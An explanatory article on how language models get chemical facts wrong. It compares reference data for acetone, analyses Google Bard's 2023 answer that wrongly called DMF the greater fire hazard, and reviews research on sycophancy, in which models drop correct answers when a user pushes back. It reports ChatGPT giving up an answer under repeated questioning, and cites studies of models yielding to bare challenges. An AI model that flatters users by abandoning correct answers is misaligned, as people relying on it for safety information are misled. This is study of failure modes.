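# False answers from language models about well-known chemicals: acetone as the test case

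## What is known about acetone, and what counts as an error about it?

Acetone is a colourless liquid with a sweetish smell. It is the simplest ketone, a compound in which a carbon atom is bonded to two other carbon atoms and double-bonded to an oxygen atom. It evaporates fast, mixes with water in any proportion and catches fire easily. Most people know it as nail polish remover. Industry uses it as a solvent and as a raw material for plastics, and the human body makes small amounts of it when it breaks down fat. World output had reached 3.7 million tonnes a year by 1995, according to *Acetone* (1999), a hazard assessment for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Chemists have measured acetone's properties many times, and anyone can look up the results. Language models still sometimes get them wrong, as Google's chatbot Bard did in 2023 when it compared acetone with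 DMF (N,N-dimethylformamide), another common solvent.

A language model is a program trained to predict text. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To answer a question, it picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After "Acetone boils at", a good model puts most of the probability on "56". This is because training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, in which acetone's boiling point appears many times. Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its parameters alone, without search or a database. The model does not look up a record when it answers this way. If training has left the probability spread over several numbers, the model still picks one, and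 the sentence reads just as smoothly. Some chatbots add retrieval, in which software fetches documents or database records and gives them to the model along with the question.

In research papers, a false or made-up statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Some writers prefer "confabulation", because in medicine a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a model answering a question about acetone perceives nothing. Confabulation is the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with an invented account, without intending to deceive. That is closer to what happens when a model has to produce a number and has no good one, though the term is still an analogy with human memory.

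### Reference values

The standard facts about a compound include two identifiers, its CAS number and its SMILES string. A CAS number is the registry number that CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, assigns to a substance. Its last digit is a check digit. Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2022) point out in *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* that the number carries no information about the structure. Nobody can therefore work out acetone's CAS number from its formula. They also warn that many websites take CAS numbers from sources other than CAS without validating them. A SMILES string is a structure written as a line of text, so a chemist who knows the structure can work it out. In acetone's CC(=O)C, each C is a carbon atom, the brackets hold a branch, "=O" is the double-bonded oxygen, and the hydrogens are implied.

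The obvious sources for acetone's identity and molar mass are *Acetone*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and PubChem's *Acetone* (2004), an entry in a US government database that collects values from many handbooks. The best boiling point comes from *Heats of Combustion and Related Properties of Pure Substances*. For each compound, Burgess and Hamins (2023) chose a reliable original source instead of averaging, and attached a 95% uncertainty. Louisiana State University's *Acetone Solvent Properties* gives the density at two temperatures.

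A liquid's flash point is the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite briefly in air. Its explosive limits are the smallest and largest shares of vapour in air, by volume, that can ignite. Its autoignition temperature is the temperature at which the vapour ignites without a spark or flame. Two good sources for acetone's safety data are IPCS's *Acetone* (2024), the International Chemical Safety Card for the compound, and NIOSH's *Acetone*, from the pocket guide of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

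| Property | Reference value | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | C₃H₆O | | NIST |
| Molar mass | 58.08 g/mol | | PubChem |
| CAS number | 67-64-1 | | NIST |
| SMILES | CC(=O)C | other spellings are valid | PubChem |
| Boiling point | 56.07 ± 0.29 °C | 1 atmosphere | Burgess and Hamins |
| Melting point | −94.9 °C | none stated | PubChem, from the *CRC Handbook* |
| Density | 0.7900 g/mL | 20 °C | LSU |
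| | 0.7844 g/mL | 25 °C | LSU |
| Vapour pressure | 24 kPa (about 180 mmHg) | 20 °C | IPCS |
| Flash point | −18 °C | closed cup | IPCS |
| Explosive limits | 2.5% to 12.8% | no temperature stated | NIOSH |
| Autoignition temperature | 465 °C | no method stated | IPCS |

### Where the authorities differ

Several of these rows could have a different value from an equally reputable source. NIOSH gives acetone's freezing point as −140 °F (−95.6 °C). OSHA's *Acetone*, from the US agency that enforces workplace safety law, gives −137 °F (−93.9 °C). The two US agencies therefore differ by 1.7 °C on acetone's melting point, and neither cites a measurement. The *CRC Handbook* value falls between them.

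Much of the spread in flash points comes from the method of measurement. A closed cup traps the vapour above the liquid, while an open cup lets some of it escape, so the liquid has to be warmer before the vapour ignites. OECD gives −17 °C for a closed cup and −9 °C for an open one, and the producer AdvanSix gives nearly the same values in its data sheet, *Acetone*. Closed-cup values also vary, from −17 °C to the "below −20 °C" in *Aceton* (2019), an entry in the hazardous-substance database of IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute. An answer of −9 °C is a correct open-cup value, although it looks wrong beside the figure on the safety card.

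Temperature does the same to density and vapour pressure. PubChem lists a vapour pressure of 180 mmHg at 20 °C and 231 mmHg at 25 °C, a rise of 28%. It also lists a density of 0.7845 g/cm³ "at 20 °C". That figure is almost certainly correct but labelled with the wrong temperature, since LSU gives nearly the same density at 25 °C and PubChem gives 0.791 at 20 °C one line earlier.

The lower explosive limit matters more, because people set safety margins by it. NIOSH and OSHA put it at 2.5% and IPCS at 2.2%. CAMEO Chemicals' *Acetone*, a datasheet for emergency crews from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, has 2.6%. PubChem lists all three. Rounding probably accounts for some of the low end. ILO Encyclopaedia's *Ketones* (2011) has 2.15%, which rounds to 2.2%, and Stanford gives the explosive range as 2 to 13%. Rounding cannot explain the gap between 2.2% and 2.5%, which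 more likely comes from different apparatus or a different rule for what counts as ignition, but none of these bodies names the test behind its figure. The upper limit varies too, from 12.8% to IFA's 14.3%. UBA, the German environment agency, matches IFA's figures even in the conversion to grams per cubic metre, so I would count the two as one measurement, not as independent confirmation.

A good datasheet can look inconsistent when its figures come from different sources. CAMEO Chemicals lists 2,500 ppm as the concentration of acetone immediately dangerous to life or health, and describes this as 10% of the lower explosive limit. The same sheet gives that limit as 2.6%, and 10% of 2.6% is 2,600 ppm. The 2.6% comes from a 1992 compilation by the US National Toxicology Program, while the 2,500 ppm comes from NIOSH, which uses a limit of 2.5%.

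Autoignition temperature has the widest gap between sources. IPCS gives 465 °C, IFA 527.5 °C and AdvanSix 560 °C. Another supplier's sheet, Monument Chemical's *Acetone*, gives "869F-1040F" (465 to 560 °C), apparently to avoid choosing one value. Differences in test method probably explain the gap. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Autoignition Temperature of Chemicals* (2015) warns that the result depends on the apparatus and that larger vessels give lower temperatures. In the procedure Fouchier and Shepherd (2024) describe, a tester injects a little fuel into a hot 500 mL flask, watches for a flame for ten minutes, then varies the temperature and the amount of fuel to find the lowest temperature at which it ignites. This test replaced an older one in 1978, according to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Autoignition Temperature of Chemicals* (2024). Figures from older apparatus may still be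 in circulation. IPCS, IFA and AdvanSix don't name the apparatus behind their numbers, so this explanation is unproven for acetone.

Published values can also change between editions. The US National Fire Protection Association gives a closed-cup flash point of −17 °C in the 1991 edition that OECD cites and −20 °C in the 2010 edition that PubChem cites. On the safety card, the flash point, explosive limits and autoignition temperature are the same in IPCS's *Acetone* (1993) as in 2024, but the recommended limit for workplace exposure fell from 750 ppm to 250 ppm. A model that answers 750 ppm is giving an outdated limit, which is a different fault from inventing a number.

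### What a fair grader needs

A grader who marks against a single number will fail correct answers. If the answer key gives OSHA's melting point of −93.9 °C and allows half a degree either way, a model that gives the handbook value of −94.9 °C would be marked wrong. A flat percentage tolerance is no better. Five per cent of the 56 °C boiling point is nearly three degrees, which is too loose for a value with an uncertainty of a third of a degree. Five per cent of the 465 °C autoignition temperature is 23 degrees, which is too strict to accept the values from IFA and AdvanSix. A percentage of a Celsius temperature also depends on the scale's arbitrary zero.

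It makes more sense to set a separate tolerance for each property, based on how much authorities differ, and to state the conditions in the question. For acetone's boiling point at one atmosphere, a tolerance of half a degree is ample. Any melting point from −95.6 to −93.9 °C should pass, as should any lower explosive limit from 2.15% to 2.6%. A question about flash point has to specify closed or open cup, and one about density or vapour pressure has to specify the temperature. For autoignition temperature, a list of accepted values, each with its source, seems safer than a range, because a range from 465 to 560 °C would also accept 500 °C, which none of these sources gives.

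Identifiers get no numerical tolerance, since one wrong digit makes a CAS number wrong. But acetone has more than one valid SMILES string, so a grader that compares an answer of CC(C)=O letter by letter with a different reference string will mark it as an error.

Some published values are still wrong. Monument Chemical lists acetone's freezing point as −107.86 °F (about −77.7 °C), which is about 17 °C too high. Laboratories routinely cool reactions in a liquid bath of acetone and dry ice at −78 °C, which would be hard to do if acetone froze at that temperature.

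### Five kinds of bad answer

Getting a number wrong is only one way for an answer to be bad. It helps to separate five.

1. A wrong value. Constructed example: "Acetone boils at 65 °C." The published values lie between 56 and 57 °C, so no choice of source or rounding rescues it.
2. A wrong inference from right values. Constructed example: "Acetone's flash point is −18 °C, so it cannot catch fire in a warm room." The figure is right and the conclusion is backwards, because above −18 °C the liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite.
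3. An answer to a question with a false premise. Constructed example, in reply to someone who asks why acetone forms a layer on top of water: "Because its density is only 0.79 g/mL." Acetone mixes completely with water and forms no layer. The mistake is easy to make, since CAMEO Chemicals adds the stock phrase "will float" to acetone's specific gravity on a sheet that also calls it water soluble.
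4. An unverifiable claim, one that nobody can trace to a source or check against a record, whether or not it is true. Constructed example: "A 1987 survey found acetone in 62% of school laboratories." With no author or title, there is nothing to look up.
5. A dangerous omission. Constructed example: "To lift old glue from a basement floor, pour on acetone, wait ten minutes and scrape." Acetone does soften many glues. But its vapour is heavier than air and can travel along the ground to a distant source of ignition, as IPCS warns, and a basement may well have a boiler in it.

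Looking up a reference value catches the first kind and usually none of the others. The fourth may turn out to be true. The fifth need not contain any false statements, so it falls outside the definition of a hallucination. It may also be the kind most likely to hurt somebody. CAMEO Chemicals records a case in which a waste bottle holding acetone and chloroform exploded, probably because it also contained a base. Advice to pour leftover acetone into the solvent waste, without mentioning what is already in the bottle, would pass a check of every fact it contains.

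## What went wrong when a chatbot compared acetone with DMF?

On 11 May 2023 Ralph Stuart, a chemical safety specialist at Keene State College, sent an answer from Google's chatbot Bard to the American Chemical Society's mailing list on chemical safety. The question was "Is DMF more of a fire hazard than acetone?" and Bard answered yes, with a table of twelve figures and several sentences of argument. *Another AI source heard from* (Stuart, 2023) reproduces the answer in full. The correct answer is no, because acetone catches fire far more readily than DMF. Half of the figures in the table were wrong. Separately, the argument got the table's meaning backwards.

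In 1984, as a technician at the University of Vermont, Stuart used DMF to dissolve about 50 dust-laden filters. Someone else's samples filled the fume hood, so he worked at its front edge and couldn't close the sash. He was dizzy after about 20 minutes, and that evening he felt faint at a softball game and had to lie down. In an August 2023 talk, *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, he asked why the laboratory hadn't used acetone instead. He suspected that the reason was fire, and gave flash points of −4 °F for acetone and 136 °F for DMF. He was therefore well placed to see that Bard was wrong. A worker who believed Bard and replaced DMF with acetone to lower the risk of fire would have increased that risk.

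Bard is now discontinued. The day before Stuart's post, Google announced that Bard had recently moved to PaLM 2, a model that was better at mathematics and reasoning (Hsiao, *What's ahead for Bard*, 2023). The answer probably came from PaLM 2, though Stuart didn't record the version. In February 2024, Google renamed the service Gemini and offered newer models under that name (Hsiao, *Bard becomes Gemini*, 2024).

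One archived answer also isn't enough to establish an error rate. A model that samples its tokens might have answered differently on a second try, and people are more likely to post striking failures than ordinary correct answers. Stuart asked the list whether others got similar responses. Kolodziej (2023) replied under the same title that the problem wasn't confined to Bard, but his only evidence was a link to a news story about the bizarre behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

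### The twelve figures

Reference values for DMF are easy to find and mostly agree. NIOSH's *Dimethylformamide* lists a flash point of 136 °F and explosive limits of 2.2% and 15.2%. Stanford University's *Dimethylformamide*, a National Research Council safety summary from 1994, lists the same limits and the same flash point (58 °C). Its autoignition temperature of 445 °C matches the 833 °F in NOAA's *N,N-Dimethylformamide*, the CAMEO Chemicals datasheet for DMF. Vapour pressures range from 2.6 mmHg at 20 °C to 3.7 mmHg at 25 °C. The only real discrepancy is in NOAA's sheet, which lists a flash point of 136 °F in the description and 153 °F in the list of properties. The higher figure is probably an open-cup value, though the sheet doesn't specify a method.

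The table below compares Bard's figures with the published values, with temperatures in Fahrenheit because Bard used it. Acetone's values come from NIOSH, except the autoignition temperature, which comes from CAMEO Chemicals. A figure is "right" if it matches a published value after rounding, "near" if its error is smaller than the difference among authorities on that property of acetone, and "wrong" if its error is larger.

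| Property | DMF: Bard | DMF: reference | Mark | Acetone: Bard | Acetone: reference | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash point | 136 °F | 136 °F | right | −40 °F | 0 °F | wrong |
| Autoignition temperature | 800 °F | 833 °F | near | 760 °F | 869 °F | near |
| Lower explosive limit | 4.1% | 2.2% (at 212 °F) | wrong | 2.5% | 2.5% | right |
| Upper explosive limit | 13.4% | 15.2% (at 212 °F) | wrong | 7.9% | 12.8% | wrong |
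| Vapour pressure at 20 °C | 10 mmHg | 2.7 mmHg | wrong | 21 mmHg | 180 mmHg | wrong |
| Density (g/cm³) | 0.95 | 0.95 | right | 0.79 | 0.79 | right |

Four figures are right, two are near and six are wrong. The marking is lenient on autoignition temperatures because published values for acetone span 95 °C. Bard's figure for acetone counts as near even though it is about 60 °C below the lowest published value. The upper limit for DMF only just counts as wrong, because it is 1.8 percentage points too low and published upper limits for acetone differ by 1.5 points.

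Bard's flash point for acetone is too low whichever source is used. Even the −20 °C (−4 °F, as in Stuart's talk) given by ATSDR, the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, is 36 °F above Bard's figure.

The vapour pressures are the worst values in Bard's table. Acetone's is less than an eighth of the true value, and DMF's is more than three times the true value. As a result, acetone's vapour pressure is only about twice DMF's in the table, when it is actually about sixty times as high.

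The wrong explosive limits are more dangerous than the wrong flash point. A flash point of −40 °F makes acetone look slightly more hazardous than it is, but this makes no difference at ordinary temperatures. Someone who took 7.9% as acetone's upper explosive limit would think that air with 10% acetone vapour was too rich to burn, when it can explode. Similarly, Bard's lower limit for DMF would make air with 3% hot DMF vapour look too lean to burn when it isn't.

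The source of Bard's wrong figures for acetone is unknown. Two of them resemble the figures for toluene, another common solvent. NIOSH's *Toluene* lists a vapour pressure of 21 mmHg and a flash point of 40 °F, and Bard gave 21 mmHg and −40 °F for acetone. But toluene's explosive limits, 1.1% and 7.1%, match nothing in Bard's acetone column, and anyone who searches through enough solvents will find a couple of matches by chance.

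### The argument

Stuart remarked that Bard's first paragraph contradicts itself and that every interpretive statement after the table contradicts the table. A claim-by-claim check supports both remarks.

The first paragraph of Bard's text gives flash points of 136 °F for DMF and −40 °F for acetone, and concludes from them that DMF "can ignite and burn at a lower temperature than acetone". Those flash points imply the opposite. The text then calls DMF the more volatile of the two, but the table a few lines below gives DMF the lower vapour pressure, which would make it less volatile. After the table, the text repeats both claims and adds that DMF has a lower autoignition temperature and "lower flammability limits".

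| Claim about DMF, compared with acetone | Bard's figures (DMF, acetone) | Reference values (DMF, acetone) | Fits Bard's table? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower flash point | 136 °F, −40 °F | 136 °F, 0 °F | no | no |
| More volatile | 10 mmHg, 21 mmHg | 2.7 mmHg, 180 mmHg | no | no |
| Lower autoignition temperature | 800 °F, 760 °F | 833 °F, 869 °F | no | yes |
| Lower explosive limit is lower | 4.1%, 2.5% | 2.2%, 2.5% | no | yes, barely |

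All four claims reverse the figures they rest on, yet two of them are true. Bard's table has the two solvents in the wrong order for autoignition temperature and for the lower explosive limit, so reading those rows backwards happens to restore the right order. A grader who compared each sentence with a database would pass both claims. It takes a comparison with Bard's own table to see that the reasoning behind them was just as bad as the rest. (If "flammability limits" meant the upper limit as well, that part of the claim is false by Bard's table and by the reference values.)

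Neither of the true claims makes DMF the greater fire hazard. Autoignition temperature matters where there is no spark or flame, and both solvents then need a temperature above 800 °F to ignite. The lower explosive limits are close, since IPCS also lists acetone's as 2.2%, and DMF's 2.2% applies at 212 °F.

The share of vapour in the air just above a liquid cannot exceed the liquid's vapour pressure divided by atmospheric pressure, which is 760 mmHg. For DMF at 20 °C, that is 2.7 ÷ 760, or about 0.4%. This is less than a fifth of the lower explosive limit, so there is too little vapour above an open dish of DMF for a spark to ignite. Measuring the limit requires heating the liquid first. For acetone, the maximum share is 180 ÷ 760, or about 24%. Air with that much acetone is too rich to burn, but the vapour thins out as it spreads, so somewhere around the dish its concentration falls within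 the explosive range of 2.5% to 12.8%.

This is why flash point is the most useful single figure for the comparison. The University of Toronto's *Flammable Substances* states that the lower the flash point, the greater the potential fire hazard. The US National Fire Protection Association's ratings put the solvents in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 4, the association gives acetone a 3, for liquids that can ignite at almost any ordinary temperature, and DMF a 2, for liquids that first need moderate heating or hot surroundings. Regulators disagree about whether to call DMF "flammable" or "combustible", as Lewin (2023) pointed out on the mailing list, but that doesn't change the order.

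Bard's own figures lead to the same conclusion. At a vapour pressure of 21 mmHg, acetone vapour could reach 2.8% of the air at 20 °C, which is above the 2.5% needed for ignition in Bard's table. At 10 mmHg, DMF vapour could reach only 1.3%, far below Bard's 4.1%. Even with six wrong values, the table implies that acetone can catch fire at room temperature and DMF cannot, so Bard should have answered no.

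The wrong values and the wrong inference were therefore separate failures, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. Stuart's post also mentions Tailwind, a product Google had just announced that would answer from documents the user chose. Such retrieval would probably have produced a better table. But the table was already in Bard's context when it generated the closing argument, and the argument still reversed what the table showed. Both flash points appeared in the sentence immediately before the first wrong conclusion. Every claim supports the "Yes" that opens the answer, and one possible cause of the wrong inference is that Bard committed to a verdict before any reasoning.

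DMF can be a serious fire hazard, though Bard's answer doesn't explain why. Its explosive range is 13 percentage points wide, compared with about 10 for acetone. It also boils at 307 °F, compared with 133 °F for acetone, so a chemist can heat it far above its flash point without boiling it away. Hot DMF is dangerous near an ignition source. But these facts don't make DMF the greater hazard in a general comparison, where both liquids are presumably at room temperature.

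### What a reader could have noticed

A reader can catch the reversals without knowing any chemistry, by noticing that 136 is more than −40, 800 is more than 760 and 4.1 is more than 2.5. For vapour pressure, Bard's text includes the correct explanation that a liquid with a higher vapour pressure evaporates more easily, so a reader can compare 10 with 21 and see that acetone is more volatile. Experience also helps, since most people who have used nail polish remover know how fast it dries.

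Bard made two small errors in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. It converted 760 °F to 400 °C instead of 404 °C, and 136 °F to 57 °C instead of 58 °C. Neither error matters for safety. Bard also gave acetone's flash point as "-40°F (-40°C)". That conversion is correct, though the matching numbers look like a mistake, because −40 is the one temperature at which the two scales agree. The flash point itself is wrong, and a reader who checked only the conversion would have missed the error.

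Someone with a little physics could also have seen that Bard's flash point, lower explosive limit and vapour pressure for acetone could not all be right. At the flash point, the vapour above a liquid has roughly reached the lower explosive limit, which for acetone is 2.5% of 760 mmHg, or 19 mmHg. If the flash point were −40 °C, as Bard stated, the vapour pressure at that temperature would have to be about 19 mmHg. Bard's table has 21 mmHg at 20 °C, a rise of only 2 mmHg over 60 degrees. That is far too small, since by CAMEO Chemicals' figures acetone's vapour pressure goes up by half between 20 °C and 30 °C alone. The calculation doesn't show which of Bard's three values were wrong, but only the lower limit was correct.

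Finding the other errors requires looking up the values. Nothing in the table suggests that acetone's upper limit should be 12.8% rather than 7.9%, or that DMF's lower limit is about half of what Bard gave. A careful reader could have noticed the reversals, switched the verdict and still copied six wrong numbers into a risk assessment. Checking the NIOSH page for each solvent is enough to find all six.

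### A favourable test on the same list

Three days before the Bard post, Craig Merlic had reported a better experience with ChatGPT on the same list. Merlic is a chemistry professor at UCLA and also directs the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety. Because Stuart had doubted that AI would be much help in predicting dangerous outcomes, Merlic (2023), in *What we know − and don't know − about what caused UD's lab evacuation*, asked ChatGPT about the safety of an incompatible mixture containing acetone. He then looked up the same chemicals in the Chemical Safety Library, a collection of hazardous reactions that chemists submit by hand. The library returned a brief warning, while ChatGPT gave a much fuller one that named the explosion hazard. Merlic concluded that "on this single test, AI seems promising".

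That seems a fair reading of the result, and Merlic was careful to limit it to one test. The task was also easier than the one Bard failed. The danger of this mixture is well known, so a good answer mainly has to repeat a warning found in many safety documents, while comparing two solvents requires several correct numbers and a correct interpretation of them. The library was also a weak comparison. Stuart (2023), replying in the same thread, noted that one of the Society's own journals had a more complete account of the hazard, with references.

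Stuart had by then tried 10 or 15 scenarios on ChatGPT. Some of the answers were as good as the one Merlic got. In other scenarios, he had to repeat the question several times before ChatGPT withdrew a wrong answer, and he wasn't sure he would have kept going if he hadn't known the right answer. He thought AI was as likely to confuse a safety question as to answer it. This is only an impression, since he didn't publish the scenarios or count the failures.

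Jack Reidy, a research safety specialist at Stanford, wrote in a reply to Merlic (2023) that ChatGPT gives correct and incorrect answers with equal confidence, and he advised checking everything independently. Bard's table, posted two days later, illustrates this. Its acetone column ends with a vapour pressure of 21 mmHg and a density of 0.79 g/cm³. Both have two significant figures and no sign of doubt. The density is right, but the vapour pressure is too low by a factor of more than eight.

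## When is a correct answer mistaken for an error?

Stuart pressed ChatGPT to withdraw some of its answers, including one that called DMF flammable. Stuart "knew this response to be incorrect". As he rephrased the question, ChatGPT's answers sounded less and less sure, and it eventually agreed that it had been wrong.

The day after Stuart reported this on the mailing list, Jeffrey Lewin, who directs chemical laboratory operations at Michigan Technological University, replied that the answer depends on which organization is asking. According to Lewin, a closed-cup flash point of 57.5 °C (135.5 °F) makes DMF a flammable liquid for OSHA and the US Department of Transportation (DOT), a combustible liquid for the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), and an ignitable waste for the Environmental Protection Agency. Stuart didn't post the exchange, so ChatGPT may have made mistakes elsewhere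 in it, such as giving the wrong flash point. But the claim he objected to is true under OSHA's workplace rules.

### Where the limits lie

These schemes sort liquids mainly by flash point, but they put the line between "flammable" and "combustible" at different temperatures. OSHA's *Flammable liquids*, the US workplace standard, counts any liquid with a flash point up to 199.4 °F (93 °C) as flammable and divides these liquids into four categories. Liquids with flash points below 73.4 °F (23 °C) are in Category 2 if they boil above 95 °F and in Category 1 otherwise. Category 3 covers flash points from there up to 140 °F (60 °C), and Category 4 covers the rest. OSHA took this system from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals.

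DOT separates flammable from combustible liquids at a flash point of 140 °F, according to a comparison by CSATF, which runs safety training for the US film industry. DMF's flash point is only four degrees below that cutoff, and NOAA's datasheet gives its transport label as "Flammable Liquid". The NFPA uses a cutoff of 100 °F. It calls liquids with flash points below that flammable and puts them in Class I. A waste guide from Wake Forest University (2017) lists acetone in Class IB. DMF belongs in Class II, which covers flash points from 100 °F up to 140 °F, so the NFPA calls it combustible.

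| Scheme | Flash point of a "flammable" liquid | Acetone (0 °F) | DMF (136 °F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, current | up to 199.4 °F | flammable, Category 2 | flammable, Category 3 |
| OSHA, 1995 | below 100 °F | flammable | combustible, Class II |
| DOT | up to 140 °F | flammable | flammable |
| NFPA | below 100 °F | flammable, Class IB | combustible, Class II |

Acetone is flammable in every row. The choice of scheme matters only for liquids with flash points between 100 °F and 199.4 °F, such as DMF.

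The second row may explain why Stuart was so sure. NOAA's *Flammable and Combustible Liquids*, a copy of OSHA's text from January 1995, defines a combustible liquid as one with a flash point of 100 °F or more. In 2012, OSHA revised the standard to fit the GHS, replacing the classes with categories and shortening the title from "Flammable and Combustible Liquids" to "Flammable Liquids", according to EHS Daily Advisor's *The Flammable Liquids Standard Defined* (2014). The old definition of a combustible liquid was in paragraph 18, and the current list of definitions skips from 17 to 19. Stuart was already using DMF in 1984, so he may well have learned the older meaning, though he doesn't specify in his post which one he meant.

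OSHA still uses the 100 °F cutoff in some cases. When someone heats a Category 3 liquid like DMF to within 30 °F of its flash point, the standard requires the same handling as for a liquid that flashes below 100 °F. For DMF, this applies from about 106 °F. Fire codes have kept the cutoff too, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *Safe Handling of Flammable and Combustible Liquids* (2023) warns laboratory staff that the codes and OSHA disagree.

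Like the limits, the terms vary. The NFPA's newer definitions use "ignitable liquid" as the general term and treat flammable and combustible liquids as two kinds of it. In the GHS, the standard warning for Category 4 is "Combustible liquid", according to *The one-stop guide to working with flammable material* from the supplier J&K Scientific. OSHA, however, counts the same category as flammable.

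The test method can change the class as well. A reader who used the higher flash point in NOAA's sheet, 153 °F, would put DMF in OSHA's Category 4 and call it combustible under DOT's limits. OSHA's standard requires a closed-cup test, so 136 °F is the right figure.

An answer's reference frame is the definition, method and conditions behind it. If a grader's answer key lists DMF as "combustible" without saying that this is the NFPA's classification, a model that correctly answers "flammable" under OSHA's rules will be marked wrong. In everyday use, "flammable" can also mean that a spark would ignite the liquid on the bench. DMF at room temperature wouldn't ignite this way, so Stuart's objection makes good practical sense if that is what he meant.

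A fair question would name the standard, as in "Is DMF a flammable liquid under OSHA's standard?" Asking for the closed-cup flash point is better, because it is the same under all four sets of limits and the grader can do the classifying. A plain "yes" to an unqualified question is incomplete but not false. The best answer gives the flash point and mentions that the authorities differ.

### Why the retreat proves little

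Chatbots often drop correct answers when a user seems to disagree, so ChatGPT's change of answer doesn't prove that its first answer was wrong. Researchers call this tendency to yield to a user's apparent opinion sycophancy. One likely cause is the use of people's ratings of answers to train a text predictor to be an assistant. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

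In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, simply asking models "are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested rebuttals of increasing strength on mathematical and medical questions, from plain contradiction to a made-up citation. Rebuttals with citations most often turned right answers into wrong ones, while plain contradiction most often turned wrong answers into right ones.

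*SycEval* counted both changes as sycophancy, which put the overall rate near 58%. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, objects that this groups warranted corrections with surrenders. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by what evidence the user supplies. A model yields without support if it gives up a right answer when the user has offered no new information, and it updates rationally if it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. By that standard, Stuart's repeating the question gave ChatGPT no good reason to qualify its answer, but citing the NFPA's 100 °F limit would have.

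In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested how much the user's wording matters. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
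|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again and change only if sure of an error | 5 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| "I think that's wrong", with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 77 | 1 |
| The right answer, stated plainly | 10 | 57 |

The bare challenge contains no information about the subject, yet the model dropped 60% of its right answers after receiving it. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%.

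These counts limit how strongly a model's backing down can suggest that its first answer was wrong. Tran's table doesn't include wrong answers that changed into other wrong answers, so suppose the model abandoned all 81 wrong answers when challenged. It would then have backed down 152 times, and in 71 of those cases, or 47%, its first answer would have been correct. Someone who thought the first answer had a 60% chance of being right should therefore still give it at least a 47% chance after seeing the model back down, a drop of at most 13 percentage points.

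Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than current commercial models, and trivia questions differ from chemistry questions. Stronger models keep their correct answers more often, but not reliably. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by showing each one an argument for a wrong option after it had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, with no user insisting on the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 switched 23.4% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and rates across the seven models ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%.

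How far this applies to Stuart's case depends on how he phrased his questions, which he didn't say. Tran's model seldom changed its answer when a question was repeated neutrally, but "Are you sure DMF is flammable?" reveals the user's doubt. The fading tone Stuart described is also a recognised stage of yielding. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a slide from a correct answer into uncertainty separately from adoption of the user's error.

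### What repeated questioning can reveal

There is still a good case for pushing back. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, argues that experiments have made pushback look worse than it is by cutting the model's reply short. Lee gave Qwen3-4B, another small model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the model had only 96 tokens for its reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, enough to work through most questions again, it corrected 43% and abandoned about 14%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points from 66%.

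Whether pushback helps depends on how good the model already is. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that pushback corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is about 76%. Suppose the same rates held for easy questions about acetone, and the model started with 95 right answers out of 100. Pushback would then fix about two errors and create about thirteen. Challenging a model is a better bet on hard questions than on simple ones, where it has more right answers to lose.

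Models also differ in how they respond to a user's challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on arithmetic, where every answer is right or wrong, and compared each challenge with a control conversation without it. After a mildly worded dispute, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points, and it usually redid the calculation in writing. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and it switched 98% of the time when it showed no new working. A changed answer that comes with a checkable calculation therefore deserves more weight than an apology. For DMF, the equivalent would be a reply that gives the flash point and the limit it falls under.

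Even when a model withdraws an answer without giving a reason, the withdrawal can carry some information, because models yield more easily when they were unsure to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty before applying any pressure. They put each question to a model 50 or 100 times, each time from scratch, and measured the spread of answers as entropy, which is zero if every answer is the same and one bit if the answers split evenly between two options. Then they suggested a different, wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to it 5.5% of the time when all its earlier answers had agreed, and 21.9% of the time when they hadn't. On medical diagnosis questions, the two rates were much closer, at 16.6% and 18.1%. So a withdrawn answer is sometimes a sign of uncertainty, but a model can also yield on a question it had answered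 the same way every time.

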